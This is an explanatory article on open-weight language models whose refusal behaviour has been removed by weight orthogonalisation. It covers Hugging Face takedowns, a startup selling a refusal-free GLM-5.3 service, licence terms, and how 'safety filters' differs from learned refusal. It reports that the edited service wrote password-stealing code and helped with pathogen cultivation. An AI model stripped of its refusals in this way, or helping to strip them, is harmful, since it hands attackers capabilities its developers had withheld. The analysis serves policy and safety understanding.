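In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had marketed for offensive cyber operations. It left up other edited models from the same publisher, including another GLM-5.3 whose files users could open only after accepting conditions, and models that other publishers advertised for offensive security. One GLM-5.3 derivative's makers claimed they had tested it on writing ransomware. A rule about a model's purpose would explain the removal, but not why the other models advertised for offensive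 security stayed up. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it treated them differently, so its criteria are unclear.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, concedes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. But he sees a difference between that and giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed, and thinks the platform should discuss it. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed one of the editing tools, replies that the edit only "turns a model into an answering machine" and that an edited model doesn't have to be used for a bad purpose.

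The disagreement over takedowns is less about the facts than about which users matter most. A takedown only inconveniences a capable attacker, but someone who couldn't do the edit themselves may lose access to the edited model, at least until they find another copy. A platform rule can therefore reduce casual access, but it can't undo the release of the original weights.

Andrew Arditi, whose work made the technique possible, told *Transformer* that he feels "a bit torn". According to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), he would like a middle course between models fully controlled by their developers and models with nearly all restrictions removed. The edit by Wang and colleagues, which removed many false refusals and kept most justified ones, is an early example of what that might look like.

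### A hosted service with the refusals removed

A deployed product can also use an edited model. In the Gizmodo article *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Wright (2026) describes a Palo Alto startup that sells access to a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals. The company says it used orthogonalisation to find and remove the mechanisms behind refusals, and it markets the edited model for security testing that other models decline.

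Delaying a release achieves little against this kind of edit. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, according to KIberblick, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and the company wanted to harden it first. It released the weights on 28 August, and the startup launched its version three days later.

The service goes through the same six stages as any other hosted product, but with different choices at each. SC Media, a trade publication relaying TechCrunch's reporting, says the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. The company offers a moderation layer that lets business customers set their own limits. Famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), an unsigned article, adds that the company doesn't let customers download the edited weights, and that for ordinary access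 it keeps only operational data, not prompts or answers. If so, the company has given up most of the information it could have gained from monitoring after an incident.

Yet a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. The established reporting doesn't settle what stops these requests. Wright attributes the limit to the models, on the company's word, but doesn't describe a mechanism. SC Media mentions a moderation layer, but it is for customers' own rules, so it doesn't explain a limit that applies to everyone.

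Some of GLM-5.3's learned refusal could have survived, as some of Kimi K2's did in the tests by Hadetskyi and colleagues. The company could also have edited the model selectively, deliberately leaving its refusals on two subjects in place, or used a hidden system prompt to tell the model to refuse them. Or an external filter could check every request or answer for those subjects.

A filter seems the most likely explanation. The service did comply with other grave requests: Wright mentioned in an October follow-up that TechCrunch got it to write code for stealing passwords and to help with growing a dangerous pathogen. An edit to the model would have to be unusually precise to remove refusals on those subjects and leave exactly two others intact, while a filter for two categories is routine. But this is an inference from how the techniques usually behave, and a customer can't check it, because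 the answer looks the same whether the model or a filter produced it and the weights are not available for testing.

The difference would matter to a regulator. If the limits are in a filter, the company can tighten or drop them for all its customers in an afternoon. If they are left over from Z.ai's training, they may be inconsistent, and nobody at the company may know exactly what they cover. In October the company added a cheaper version based on a DeepSeek model. Any leftover refusals in that version would come from DeepSeek's training, so the two products could have different limits, whereas a filter could apply the same limits to both.

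Wright's first article also describes the company's method inconsistently. Wright writes that the company "intentionally trained" its models to handle questionable tasks, but a few paragraphs later that it used orthogonalisation, which involves no training on tasks. The company's claim that the edit leaves "everything else" alone is doubtful, because other researchers who edited models in this way found lower TruthfulQA scores in nearly every case and, in some, more agreement with users.

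### Licences

A model's licence could forbid removing its refusals even where a platform allows it, but some licences barely address the question. OpenAI released its GPT-OSS models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people modify and redistribute the software. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which KIberblick notes is not MIT, another standard permissive licence. Famesystems reports that GLM-5.3's licence allows commercial reuse, which made a paid service possible.

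Other developers do try to protect their safety training. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids people to circumvent or remove "usage restrictions or other safety measures", which is broad enough to cover learned refusal. Google's 2024 prohibited use policy for its first Gemma models forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters".

Read literally, Google's phrase does not cover refusal ablation. Someone who downloads Gemma's weights gets a model that has learned to refuse, without a separate filter, so a person who edits the weights could argue that they circumvented no filter. Google could answer that everyone understands "filters" to include learned refusals here, and that the same clause also forbids driving the model to act against the policy. A court might well agree with Google. Still, a developer who wants to forbid refusal ablation would do better to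 prohibit altering the model so that it declines fewer harmful requests.

A licence deters people who worry about being sued, so it may keep a company from selling an edited model, but it does little to stop someone from using one privately.

### What "safety filters" leads people to believe

News reports use the phrase the same way Google's policy does. Stokel-Walker says the three tags mean that "safety filters and guardrails have been removed from the models". A day later, the Taiwanese report repeated this explanation using 安全篩選器, the Chinese for "safety filters". Renascence used stronger wording in its headline, *Open-weight AI models now sold with safety filters stripped*.

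The phrase does fit some image generators. Stable Diffusion, an open model from 2022, came with a separate program that checked each finished picture and blacked out those it classified as obscene. Rando and colleagues (2022) studied this program in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. People could remove it without changing the generator itself. Readers who remember this will naturally picture the same thing when they hear that someone stripped the filters from a language model.

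The most serious misunderstanding is probably about the original model. People who think an edited model has had its filters removed would conclude that the unedited model has filters. A company that believes this might build a customer chatbot on an ordinary open-weight model and see no need to add any. OpenAI warns against this assumption in its model card for GPT-OSS, but a manager who reads only the headlines would not know to look there.

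The version of Claude or ChatGPT that people use at work could not be edited as GLM-5.3 was unless somebody inside the company did it or the weights leaked. The operator of a hosted edited model may have added filters to it.

Calling learned refusal a filter also wrongly suggests that it can be switched back on. An operator who regrets using an edited model has to return to the original weights, train the model to refuse again, or add an external filter, which would not reverse the edit's other changes to the model.

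Researchers who test an edited model through a deployed product can mistake the product's filtering for the model's refusals. If the product declined 20 of 100 harmful requests but a filter blocked 15 of those 20, the model itself refused at most 5 of the 85 requests that reached it, or about 6%. Reporting 20% would make the edit look far less effective than it was. Separating the model's refusals from the filter's requires either the model's weights or the operator's logs.

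"Guardrails" is the better word for a headline because it covers everything that restricts a product, without saying where the restriction is. Despite its own headline, Renascence gives buyers the sound advice that they can no longer treat a model's refusal as a reliable control on its own. A company that follows this advice has to ask its supplier what each part of the product would still block if the model refused nothing.
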